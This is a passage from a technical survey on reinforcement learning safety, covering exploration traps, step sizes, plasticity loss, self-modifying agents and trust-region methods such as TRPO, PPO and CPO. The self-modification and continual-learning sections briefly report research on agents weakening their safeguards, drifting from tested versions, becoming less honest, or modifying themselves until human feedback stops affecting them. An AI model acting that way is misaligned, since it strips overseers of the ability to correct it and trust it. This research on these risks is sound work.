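An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up asymptotic optimality. Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that starts with a *prior*, a probability for each computable environment, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the actions that maximise its expected reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is optimal on average under its prior but does not earn the highest reward in every environment. It explores only when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up.

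Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to B never giving a reward, 1/4 to B giving one from the start, and the remaining 1/4 across later starting steps. Each step's reward counts 90% as much as the previous step's, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1.

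Always taking A is worth 0.5. If the agent tries B on the first step, it has a 1/4 chance of finding that its future rewards are worth 1. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and goes back to A, which leaves it with 0.45. Trying B is therefore worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875 on average, which is better than always taking A.

Suppose the agent tries B at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that B will ever give a reward has fallen to 1/103. Another trial is worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from staying with A, so the agent never tries B again.

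The agent in this example stops trying B only because a failed trial loses one step's reward, and no trial is dangerous. Considered alone, a trial is worth making if the chance that B now pays is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If every failed trial also had a 10% chance of destroying the agent, that threshold would rise to about 16%. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot raise its threshold when trials are dangerous, because it must keep trying B whatever the risk.

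The Bayesian agent may miss a better option as a result. If B starts giving rewards at step 5,000, the agent keeps taking A and gets half the reward it could. The seller who settled on the wrong price stopped learning for a similar reason. Laurent Orseau proved that Bayesian agents can fall permanently short in this way, and Leike reports that he called it the "good enough effect". Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it isn't worth the risk.

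Whether the agent stops at a sensible point depends on its prior. Leike constructs a "dogmatic prior" that can hold AIXI to almost any chosen policy by giving a high probability to worlds in which any departure from that policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold, the agent never departs from it and so never gets evidence against this belief. In a bit-prediction task, this prior can hold the agent to a policy that gets only one bit in three right, when tossing a coin would get half of them right. A poor prior can also have the opposite effect and steer the agent into traps, as Ebtekar and Cohen note.

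### Ways out and what they assume

Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, including one in which the 21st run along a cliff brings paradise. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question. An adult who knows some physics can dismiss the idea.

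In the online discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that people don't need exhaustive exploration because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. The post's author replied that people are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

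The objection does weaken the theorem, because the proof fails for a learner whose prior excludes the imagined paradise. But the reply is right that the Heaven or Hell problem remains. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether an old bridge will hold its weight. Both answers are consistent with physics, and the robot might be destroyed if it crosses to find out. A good prior helps only if it contains the relevant facts about this bridge, or about enough similar ones. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* points out that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the necessary knowledge. That knowledge is hard to pass on to the algorithm because much of it is complex and partly intuitive.

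In a simulator, the learner can make fatal mistakes without doing harm. Training this way assumes that the simulator reproduces real-world traps, including any that its designers don't know about. If the real bridge has a rusted beam and the simulated one doesn't, the robot will learn that crossing is safe. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after training and may behave unpredictably in them.

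Cohen and colleagues compare this kind of protected training to raising a child. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that "breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not". The child can then learn from recoverable mistakes which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate. Applying this approach to an artificial agent assumes that what it learns in the protected setting will carry over to the dangers that were kept out.

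Researchers can also restrict the class of problems, commonly to MDPs with finitely many states, each of which the learner can reach from every other. In *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) observe that this condition rarely holds in practice, even in simple games. In Breakout, for example, a brick wall with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but a player who starts with a full wall can never reach it.

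Unreachable states are a problem for algorithms based on *optimism*, which treat an uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. Such an algorithm assigns the maximum reward to states it has never seen and may keep trying to reach them, which makes its regret grow in proportion to time. Fruit and colleagues' method stops pursuing an unseen state through a given action once it has tried that action often enough without getting there. After a million steps in a problem with ten states and ten actions, the cutoff is about 100 tries. Regret then grows more slowly than time, and the method doesn't need to know in advance which states are reachable. But the guarantee assumes that the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out traps.

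The restriction makes exploration harmless, but the learner still has to explore. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that, in many such problems, any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero must take suboptimal actions infinitely often. This happens when another model fits everything the learner would see under the best policy but has a different best policy, so the learner has to keep checking that the other model is wrong. Endless exploration can therefore be necessary even without far-fetched worlds where a cliff run leads to paradise.

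Leike gives a condition that doesn't require a finite MDP. It compares a learner that behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the best policy with one that follows the best policy from the start. An environment is *recoverable* if the first learner's prospects become as good as the second's as t grows. With suitable discounting of future rewards, an agent that is asymptotically optimal on average then also has regret that grows more slowly than time. The condition again excludes lasting damage, and a learner on its own can't safely test whether it holds, because the test may require entering a state it can't leave.

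## Why can a large gradient step do lasting damage?

A learner that follows the slope instead of searching globally still has to decide how far to move each time. Gradient descent sets the length of each step by multiplying the slope by a number η, the *step size* (also called the learning rate). The slope describes the loss only near the current setting, so it may not predict the loss at the end of a long step.

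### Overshooting the minimum

The function f(x) = 5x² is lowest at x = 0, and its slope at x is 10x. A gradient step with step size η takes x to (1 − 10η)x, so a step size of 0.19 multiplies the error by −0.9, and a step size of 0.21 multiplies it by −1.1. Both make the learner jump across the minimum, but it lands closer each time with 0.19 and further away with 0.21. Starting from x = 1, the error after fifty steps is about 0.005 with the smaller step size and about 117 with the larger.

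*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that gradient descent on a quadratic diverges once the curvature S (the rate at which the slope changes) exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. Here S is 10, so the limit on the step size is 0.2. With several parameters, the direction with the highest curvature sets the limit for all of them. If a second parameter has a curvature of only 0.1, a step size of 0.19 shrinks its error by 1.9% per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 120 steps. A learner with few trials therefore has a reason to use the largest stable step size, although it rarely knows the curvature in advance.

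Even a run that converges can cross a safety limit on the way. Suppose x is a controller's gain minus the best gain, and any gain more than 0.5 below the best overheats the motor. Starting from x = 1 with a step size of 0.19, the learner next tries −0.9, 0.81, −0.73, 0.66 and −0.59. Three of these five trials overheat the motor, yet the loss falls at every step, so an engineer who watched only the loss would see steady improvement. A step size of 0.15 or less would have kept every trial within the limit.

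*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) proves a condition that keeps every step within a distance r of the minimum of a bowl-shaped region. If the curvature is at most β and the learner is at distance d from the minimum, the step size must not exceed 1/β or (r − d)/(βd), whichever is smaller. The slope is at most βd, so no step can be longer than r − d, the distance left to the edge. With β = 10, d = 1 and r = 1.25, the limit is 0.025, an eighth of the largest stable step size. The limit loosens as the learner nears the minimum. But applying it requires knowing the distance to the minimum, which is usually unknown while the learner is still searching for it.

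Neural network training often recovers from steps larger than the quadratic rule allows. In one of Cohen and colleagues' runs, an image classifier trained with a step size of 0.01 reached the critical curvature of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The parameters began to swing back and forth and the training loss rose. Then the curvature fell below 200 and the swings died down. Swinging between the walls of a valley pushes the parameters, on average, towards places where the valley is wider. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so swinging can't reduce it. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) models the same behaviour in Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. A temporary rise in loss does little harm to a classifier training on stored images, but when the learner controls a physical machine, each swing is a trial that could break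 something.

### When the policy collects its own data

After a bad step, an image classifier computes its next gradient from the same stored images, so the next step usually corrects the error. In reinforcement learning, a bad update produces a bad policy, which then collects the data for the next update, so there is no fixed dataset to correct the error. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, training can become unstable as the policy changes because an agent's actions affect its future data.

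Suppose a learner chooses between options A and B, and B is better. It starts by picking each half the time. In one batch of trials A happens to do well, and an oversized step cuts the probability of picking B to 0.1%. The next 100 trials have only about a 10% chance of including B at all. If the learner turns its parameters into probabilities with a softmax, the usual method, the slope of the expected reward is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking B, so the slope is now about 250 times smaller than it was at the start. B is still better and still available, but the learner has almost stopped collecting the evidence that would lead it back to B.

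Language models trained by reinforcement learning can collapse in a similar way. The model stops exploring and settles on a narrow range of answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes this as the most common way a run fails. An early sign is that *entropy*, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, falls from 0.4 to below 0.05. Many training methods sample several answers to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Once every answer gets the same score, none is above average and the group contributes nothing to the update.

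Large steps are only part of the cause. The guide lists a smaller step size among its first fixes, and it describes runs that look stable for about 80 steps and then collapse because the step size stayed at its peak while entropy fell. But it attributes the typical entropy collapse to a cap on how much an update may raise an answer's probability, which keeps rare answers rare. A badly designed limit on policy change can therefore narrow the data too.

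The loop can also start from chance alone. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) simulates a simple model that answers each problem several times and earns reward for matching its own majority answer. The problems share a parameter, so reinforcing an answer to one affects the others. At the start, the majority answer is right on 80% of problems and neither of the two possible answers is more common overall, so only sampling noise can push the model toward one of them. Some runs still end with the model giving the same answer to more than three-quarters of the problems.

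A policy can collapse without losing the underlying skill. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) examines small language models learning to call software tools. Training over-reinforced the special markers that separate tool calls from ordinary text, and fragments of these markers began appearing in ordinary replies. Training on worked examples beforehand stabilised one model, while another reached much higher scores but still collapsed occasionally.

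### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

An update can also damage the learner in ways that better data won't immediately repair. In *catastrophic forgetting*, learning a new task destroys performance on an old one. Suppose two tasks share one parameter, which must be near 1 for the first task and near −1 for the second. Training on the second task alone moves the parameter to −1, because the training loss doesn't include errors on the first. A large network may have settings that suit both tasks, but the gradient on the new task doesn't favor those settings over others that suit only the new task. How much a language model forgets also depends on the fine-tuning method.

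*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new, which can happen even while it still performs well on old tasks. Psychologists described it in artificial networks around 2000, and Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested it systematically with modern methods. They paired the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet picture collection to make a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, or worse, at every step size tested, so small steps alone did not prevent the loss.

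In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on five classes of images, then ten, and so on up to 100, and compared it at each stage with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The older network did better at first. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The reinforcement-learning result was more severe. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that already limits how far each update changes the policy. When the floor's friction changed every two million time steps, the robot did worse after each change. With constant friction, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million it failed in every episode. The simulator returned the robot to a standard state each time, so it could not get permanently stuck in a bad state.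 The lasting damage was in the network, where most units had gone dormant.

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) explains why gradient descent can fail to repair such a network. A common type of unit adds a number called a bias to its weighted input and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose the weighted input always lies between 0 and 1, and one oversized step moves the bias from 0 to −3. The unit now outputs zero for every input. A small change to its bias or weights doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero and gradient descent stops adjusting them. A new task helps only if its inputs are large enough to reactivate the unit.

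Duplicate units form another such trap. Two units with identical connections produce the same output and receive the same update, so they stay identical and the network has fewer distinct features. Joudaki and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent cannot separate them. In small networks, one step with random noise about 1% the size of the gradient was enough to start an escape, but vision transformers, which process images, stayed near the trap. Joudaki and colleagues also argue that compressing information into fewer features helps a network generalise on its current task but pushes the network towards these traps.

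Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, helps in some settings but not others. Joudaki and colleagues found that it helped separate artificially duplicated units, but it made plasticity loss worse in Dohare and colleagues' long task sequences. Dohare's group had more success with a penalty on large weights and with *continual backpropagation*, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values.

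Newer work on language models finds a milder effect than the ant's collapse. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, repeatedly trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using five billion tokens (word fragments) per language in each cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it. The two smallest models began to deteriorate after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The changes were typically small percentages.

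Doubling the number of parameters delayed the onset of plasticity loss by a factor of about 1.8. If that trend held for much larger models, one with a billion parameters would show signs after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about nine trillion. Three of the models tested also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so the loss doesn't require sudden changes of task. Sudden changes do seem to make it worse, since Liu and Mou found on four benchmarks that networks kept their plasticity much longer when one task blended gradually into the next.

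Researchers still disagree about why networks lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that the loss surface becomes flat in too many directions, leaving little slope to follow. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links the problem to steps that become too small in effect. As a network's weights grow, an update of the same length changes them proportionately less. Raising the step size again can restore some of the ability to learn, so a learner that only shrinks its steps may become harder to correct.

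### Agents that modify themselves

An agent that can rewrite its own policy can still suffer such decline. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that self-modification is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects and judges them by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this guarantee fails if the agent's choices are slightly imperfect.

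The agent earns between 0 and 1 per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so its future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). Its choices may fall short of the best value by at most ε. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the first step, so the agent may accept any plan in which δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). This limit grows exponentially with t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it reaches the maximum value of 10 after about 66 steps. The agent could therefore adopt a plan that makes it useless by then, because discounting shrinks the loss to less than 0.01 at the first step. If it couldn't modify itself and kept to the same error limit at every step, it would never risk more than 0.01 in future value.

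Errors of knowledge don't compound this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but misjudges each step's reward by up to 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 of the possible 10, however long it runs. The exponential result is a worst case. It assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time, that modifications have no direct effect on reward or the environment, and that nobody corrects the agent. The result is also worrying only if people care more about the distant future than the agent's discounting implies. Tětek and colleagues think this is likely, since designers often discount to make planning easier.

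*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; originally titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*) studies a different kind of decline, in an agent that may enlarge the set of rules it can learn whenever that raises its own measure of success. Suppose the agent classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, and adds a power of x whenever this improves the fit. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 points, including random ones, so a perfect fit no longer shows how well the rule will work on new points.

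It has been proved that a self-modifying agent can guarantee learning from a finite sample, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the complexity of all the rules it could reach has a fixed limit. One proposed rule is to accept a modification only if it keeps the agent within such a limit and improves its results on separate validation data by a set margin. If the true error starts at 30%, the best possible is 10%, and each accepted change must lower it by at least one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

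The theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply to a reinforcement learner whose policy shapes its own data. It also covers changes to only one part of the agent at a time, and the safeguard works only if the agent can't weaken it. Without a limit, the guarantee no longer holds, though learning may still succeed in practice. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, extends the argument, warning that in principle an agent could modify itself until human feedback no longer changes its behaviour.

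Wang and colleagues also bound the effect of ordinary updates, and this bound grows with the sum of their step sizes. With a million training examples, a curvature limit of 10 and slopes no larger than 1, step sizes that add up to 1 keep the expected gap between training loss and true loss below about 0.044. If they add up to 2, the bound is about 1,900, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. Limiting each step is therefore not enough for this guarantee, since many small steps can add up to the same total as a few large ones.

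### Can a saved copy undo the damage?

Reloading a checkpoint exactly reverses damage inside the learner. Without a saved copy, the damage may be impossible to reverse. For example, one gradient step on f(x) = 5x² with a step size of 0.1 takes every starting point to zero, so the starting point can't be recovered from the result.

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, makes the same point about neural networks, whose weights serve many behaviours at once. Konduru proposes freezing the original weights as a permanent saved copy and storing new behaviour in a removable add-on. In Konduru's experiments, unloading the add-on restored the original behaviour to within numerical precision, while models with altered weights still behaved differently after an attempted reset.

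Someone also has to notice the damage in time. Loss of plasticity is easy to miss because a network can still perform well on its current task after it has begun to lose the ability to learn another. An engineer who keeps only the highest-scoring copy may keep a damaged one. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked weight size, dormant units and attention patterns, and none reliably matched the decline in plasticity. Their Vietnamese test revealed it, but each test used an eighth as much data as the training cycle it checked.

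The saved policy may also no longer suit its environment. If the floor has become more slippery since the engineer saved it, the restored robot has to relearn how to walk. Restoring the old policy also doesn't undo the effects of the bad policy's actions or remove the data it collected, which can mislead the restored learner if it trains on them again.

These limits matter most for systems that keep learning while people use them. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers language-model agents that do this. Developers can choose the training data before release, but afterwards an agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The essay compares this to people paid by the hour, who may become less honest about how they spend their time. Its main concern is *unbounded* updates, which let an agent drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested.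 The test results then become less informative about the agent people are using. Repeating the tests would help but take a lot of resources. If many agents share what they learn, a bad lesson can also spread from one to the others.

One remedy in the essay is to apply each update only after a monitor has approved the output behind it. This keeps bad lessons out of the weights if the monitor detects them. Developers could also save many copies of the agent, though according to the essay this may become too expensive. Saving an agent with 70 billion parameters every hour, at two bytes per parameter, would fill about 100 terabytes a month. Saving only a small removable add-on would take far less space. In the essay's view, bounded updates, preferably stored as readable text, should be enough for most on-the-job learning, but the hardest research tasks may still need unbounded changes to the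 weights.

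## How do trust regions limit each change of policy?

Restoring a saved copy repairs a learner after a bad update, but a learner can also limit each update in advance by moving its policy only as far as it can predict the result from existing data. The new policies within that distance form its *trust region*. The distance measures how much the learner's choices change, because the same small change in a neural network's parameters can alter its behaviour greatly or hardly at all.

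### Mixing in a little of a new policy

In *policy iteration*, a classic method, the learner repeatedly estimates how good each action is under its current policy, then switches to the *greedy* policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in every state. With exact estimates, no switch makes the policy worse. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, point out that approximate estimates remove this guarantee. As before, each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. If the estimated values are off by up to e, a greedy switch can lower the policy's value by as much as 2γe/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and values on a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.001 can lower the value by up to about 0.2.

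In their alternative, *conservative policy iteration*, the new policy follows the greedy one with a small probability α in each state and the old one otherwise. The right α depends on the *advantage* of the greedy policy's actions. An action's advantage is how much more reward the learner can expect from taking it once and then returning to its current policy than from following the current policy throughout.

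Let A be the greedy policy's average advantage over the states that the current policy visits, and R the largest possible reward. Kakade and Langford prove that setting α to (1−γ)A/4R raises the policy's value by at least A²/8R. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the new policy departs from the old one on at most about one decision in 4,000, and its value rises by at least 0.00125.

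The method stops when the advantage it can find is no larger than the error in its search for greedy policies. If that error is 0.1 on the same scale, the method stops within 7,200 rounds with high probability. Each round needs trials that start from a chosen distribution of states, so the learner must be able to restart. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that this ability is a much stronger assumption than having only "irreversible" experience, where the learner follows a single path and cannot reset.

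### Why old data mispredict a distant policy

The old policy's data show which states it visits and which actions have an advantage there. A new policy takes different actions, so it also reaches different states. Trust-region methods leave out this change in states when they predict the new policy's performance. Their prediction, called the *surrogate*, combines the new policy's action probabilities with how often the old policy visits each state.

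Suppose a delivery robot's current policy takes two consecutive bends slowly. Taking only one bend at speed earns an extra point, but taking both at speed tips the robot over and loses 10 points. A new policy takes each bend at speed with independent probability p. The surrogate adds the two separate advantages and predicts a gain of 2p. The robot gains a point with probability 2p(1−p) and loses 10 with probability p², so its average gain is 2p − 12p². At p = 0.05, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.1 and the true gain is 0.07. At p = 0.5, it predicts a gain of 1, but the robot loses 2 points on average.

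The surrogate fails here even though both advantages are exact. The old policy never arrives at the second bend at speed, so its data contain nothing about that state. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) explain the general pattern in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. The surrogate accounts for the first decision on which the two policies disagree but not for later ones, so its error comes from cases where they disagree at least twice. Halving the size of the change therefore halves the predicted gain but cuts the error to about a quarter. So if the surrogate predicts any gain, a small enough step in that direction will improve the policy.

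### The TRPO bound

Kakade and Langford's guarantee covers only mixtures of two policies, which are awkward to use with neural networks. Schulman and colleagues extended it to any pair of policies by measuring the change with the *KL divergence*. In a given state, this is the sum over all actions of the old probability times the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as they separate. The bound is

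true performance ≥ predicted performance − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state under the old policy. The factor 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the learner, or 100 when γ is 0.99. It appears twice because a policy has about that many chances to make a different choice, and each different choice can alter the states it visits for about that many steps.

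If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals its current performance. A learner that always picks the policy with the highest right-hand side therefore never gets worse. But the penalty allows only very small changes. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so when the predicted gain is 0.1, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the divergence is below about 0.0000025. A policy that chose each of two actions 50% of the time could raise one of them only to about 50.1%.

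Part of this severity comes from the proof, which first measures the change by *total variation* (half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities) and then converts it to KL divergence. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a tighter conversion, which would halve C but still leave the steps tiny. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the update that maximises the total-variation form of the bound never moves further than (1−γ)/(8γ), however large the predicted gain. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.0013, or a different action on roughly one decision in 800.

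### The larger steps used in practice

Schulman and colleagues call the theoretical steps "prohibitively small". Their practical algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate within a fixed limit on the KL divergence. They set this limit to 0.01 in all their experiments, about 4,000 times the figure in the worked example. With this limit, a policy that chooses two actions equally often can raise the probability of one to 57% in a single update.

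TRPO departs from the theory in two more ways. It limits the average divergence over the states visited rather than the largest divergence in any state, which is impractical to check for big problems. It also treats the estimated advantages as if they were exact.

These changes remove the guarantee that performance never falls. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) prove a weaker guarantee that limits the fall. If δ is the limit on average KL divergence, an exact update can lower performance by at most √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)², where ε is now the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this bound is 1,400. But a policy whose choices are at most 1 worse per step can't lose more than 100 in total with this discount, so the bound is uninformative. With these values of γ and ε, it becomes informative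 only if δ is below about 0.00005.

The case for TRPO's larger steps is therefore empirical. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and TRPO produced the best solutions. A similar method with a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit did well on two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forwards. The cart-and-pole task, also simulated, is small enough to check the largest divergence in any state. Limiting that divergence instead of the average made learning slightly slower but otherwise had a similar effect.

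### PPO's clipping rule

TRPO is complicated to run on large networks because it needs information about curvature as well as slope. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which replaces TRPO's limit with a rule that needs only the slope. PPO trained the simulated ant whose network later went dormant.

PPO collects a batch of actions with the current policy and estimates each action's advantage. For each action, it tracks a ratio r, the action's new probability divided by its old one, which starts at 1. Each action contributes r times its advantage to the surrogate objective, and the learner makes several passes over the batch to increase this objective.

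Without a limit, the learner would keep raising the probability of every action that turned out well. PPO therefore computes a second version of each contribution, with r limited to a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, and uses the smaller of the two versions. For example, if an action has an old probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +2, its contribution rises with its probability until the probability reaches 0.6, then stays at 2.4, so the learner gains nothing by raising the probability further. If the advantage is −2, the contribution rises as the probability falls, until the probability reaches 0.4.

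Using the smaller version lets the learner correct mistakes. Suppose updates for other actions have lowered the good action's probability to 0.25, so r is 0.5. The restricted version is flat there, at 1.6, so training on it would not raise the probability again. The unrestricted version is 1.0, which is smaller, so PPO uses it, and its slope still raises the good action's probability.

Schulman and colleagues compared several versions on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit, the average score was −0.39, because training on one task left the robot performing much worse than a random policy. A range of 0.8 to 1.2 scored 0.82, while a narrower range scored 0.76 and a wider one scored 0.70. The best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74.

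Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that most of PPO's gain over TRPO came from details of the code that researchers mention only in passing or leave out of their papers, rather than from clipping.

### Why clipping does not bound the change

Once an action's ratio reaches its limit, the clipping rule removes the incentive to move it further, but doesn't stop it from moving. All the actions share one network, so an update that improves one action can also change the probability of another that has already reached its limit. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, checked a million samples and found that the conditions for this held in 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. On almost every task, some ratios rose above 4, although the upper limit was 1.2.

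Even a ratio that stays in range doesn't bound the KL divergence, because PPO checks only the action the learner took. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the new one gives them 0.5, 0 and 0.5. If the learner took the first action, the ratio is 1, but the KL divergence is infinite because the new policy never takes the second action. Wang and colleagues' variant starts clipping when the KL divergence grows too large and adds an incentive to move back. In their tests, it learned faster than PPO and reached better policies.

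*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) argues that the infinite divergence matters less than it seems because TRPO's guarantee depends on total variation, which stays finite. In the example, total variation is 0.25. If the ratios of all actions stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, it could not exceed 0.1. That limit is still about 80 times the largest step the theory would prescribe at γ = 0.99, and PPO doesn't keep all the ratios in that range.

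### Trust regions for language models

Interest in this theory has revived because developers commonly train language models with PPO or its variants. The policy picks one token at a time, and training usually gives a single reward for the whole answer. This reward is usually not discounted, so γ = 1 and the TRPO bound divides by zero.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove two replacement bounds for answers of at most T tokens. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the first subtracts 2T(T−1) times the square of the largest total variation at any token from the predicted gain. For answers of 1,000 tokens, a predicted gain of 0.1 then guarantees improvement only if that total variation is below about 0.0002, so long answers restrict policy changes as much as distant horizons did in TRPO. The second bound subtracts four times the total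 variation summed over all the tokens in an average answer, which makes it far more lenient when the change is concentrated in a few tokens. If the policy changes by 0.01 at only one token in each answer, the first bound subtracts about 200 and the second 0.04.

Qi and colleagues also argue that PPO's ratio is a poor measure of change when the policy chooses among many thousands of tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although it shifts only about 1% of the total probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 shifts 19%, but the ratio is 0.81, so the clipping rule allows it. PPO thus restricts updates to rare tokens, which the model may need to explore, while permitting changes large enough to destabilise training.

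The problem is worse in practice because separate programs often generate the answers and train the model. They compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, so the ratios of rare tokens vary widely even before the model has changed. Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, replaces the ratio with an estimate of total variation or KL divergence. In its simplest form, the estimate is based on the change in the sampled token's probability. On competition mathematics problems, a model with 30 billion parameters trained more stably and scored higher with DPPO than with GRPO, a common variant of PPO.

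Another criticism of PPO is that it applies the same limit to strong and weak evidence. *ETR* (2026) approximates the best step for a single sample under a KL penalty and finds that it is proportional to the size of the advantage. If an advantage of 2 justifies a ratio of 1.2, an advantage of 0.2 justifies only 1.02, yet PPO allows both to reach 1.2. The paper's method adjusts the allowed range to the size of the advantage. This helps only if the advantage estimates are reliable, since a large estimate produced by noise would also allow a larger step.

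*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) returns to the problem that Kakade and Langford started from, that greedy updates can go wrong under approximation. It develops a variant of policy iteration that keeps a lower-bound guarantee under approximation. When added to two standard deep-learning methods, the variant matched or beat all the baselines on classical control tasks.

All these methods limit how far each update moves the policy from the one that collected the latest data. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, which is one reason developers often add a KL penalty that discourages a language model from moving far from its starting version.

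### Adding a limit on expected cost

A policy can increase its reward by becoming more dangerous, and a trust region alone does not prevent this. Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) gives the learner a second score, called a cost, and limits its expected total. The cost might be 1 for every step a robot spends in an unsafe area.

At each update, CPO uses the current policy's data to predict both the reward and the cost of nearby policies. It picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those that stay within the trust region and under the cost limit. If no policy in the region meets the limit, it ignores reward for that update and takes the step that lowers the predicted cost fastest.

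Predictions of cost have the same weakness as predictions of reward. Achiam and colleagues prove that an update may exceed the cost limit by up to √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)², where ε now refers to advantages in cost. With the same numbers as before, this bound is again 1,400, although a cost of 1 on every step adds up to only 100.

The experiments gave better results than this bound guarantees. Simulated robots learned to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to gather apples while avoiding bombs, and their costs settled close to the limit. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward was much harder to get right. For an ant-like robot, a multiple of 1 led to very high costs, and with a multiple of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

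OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was a harder test. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, used it to train three kinds of simulated robot to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes among hazards, in 18 environments whose layout changed with every episode. The limit was an average of 25 steps with an unsafe contact per 1,000-step episode.

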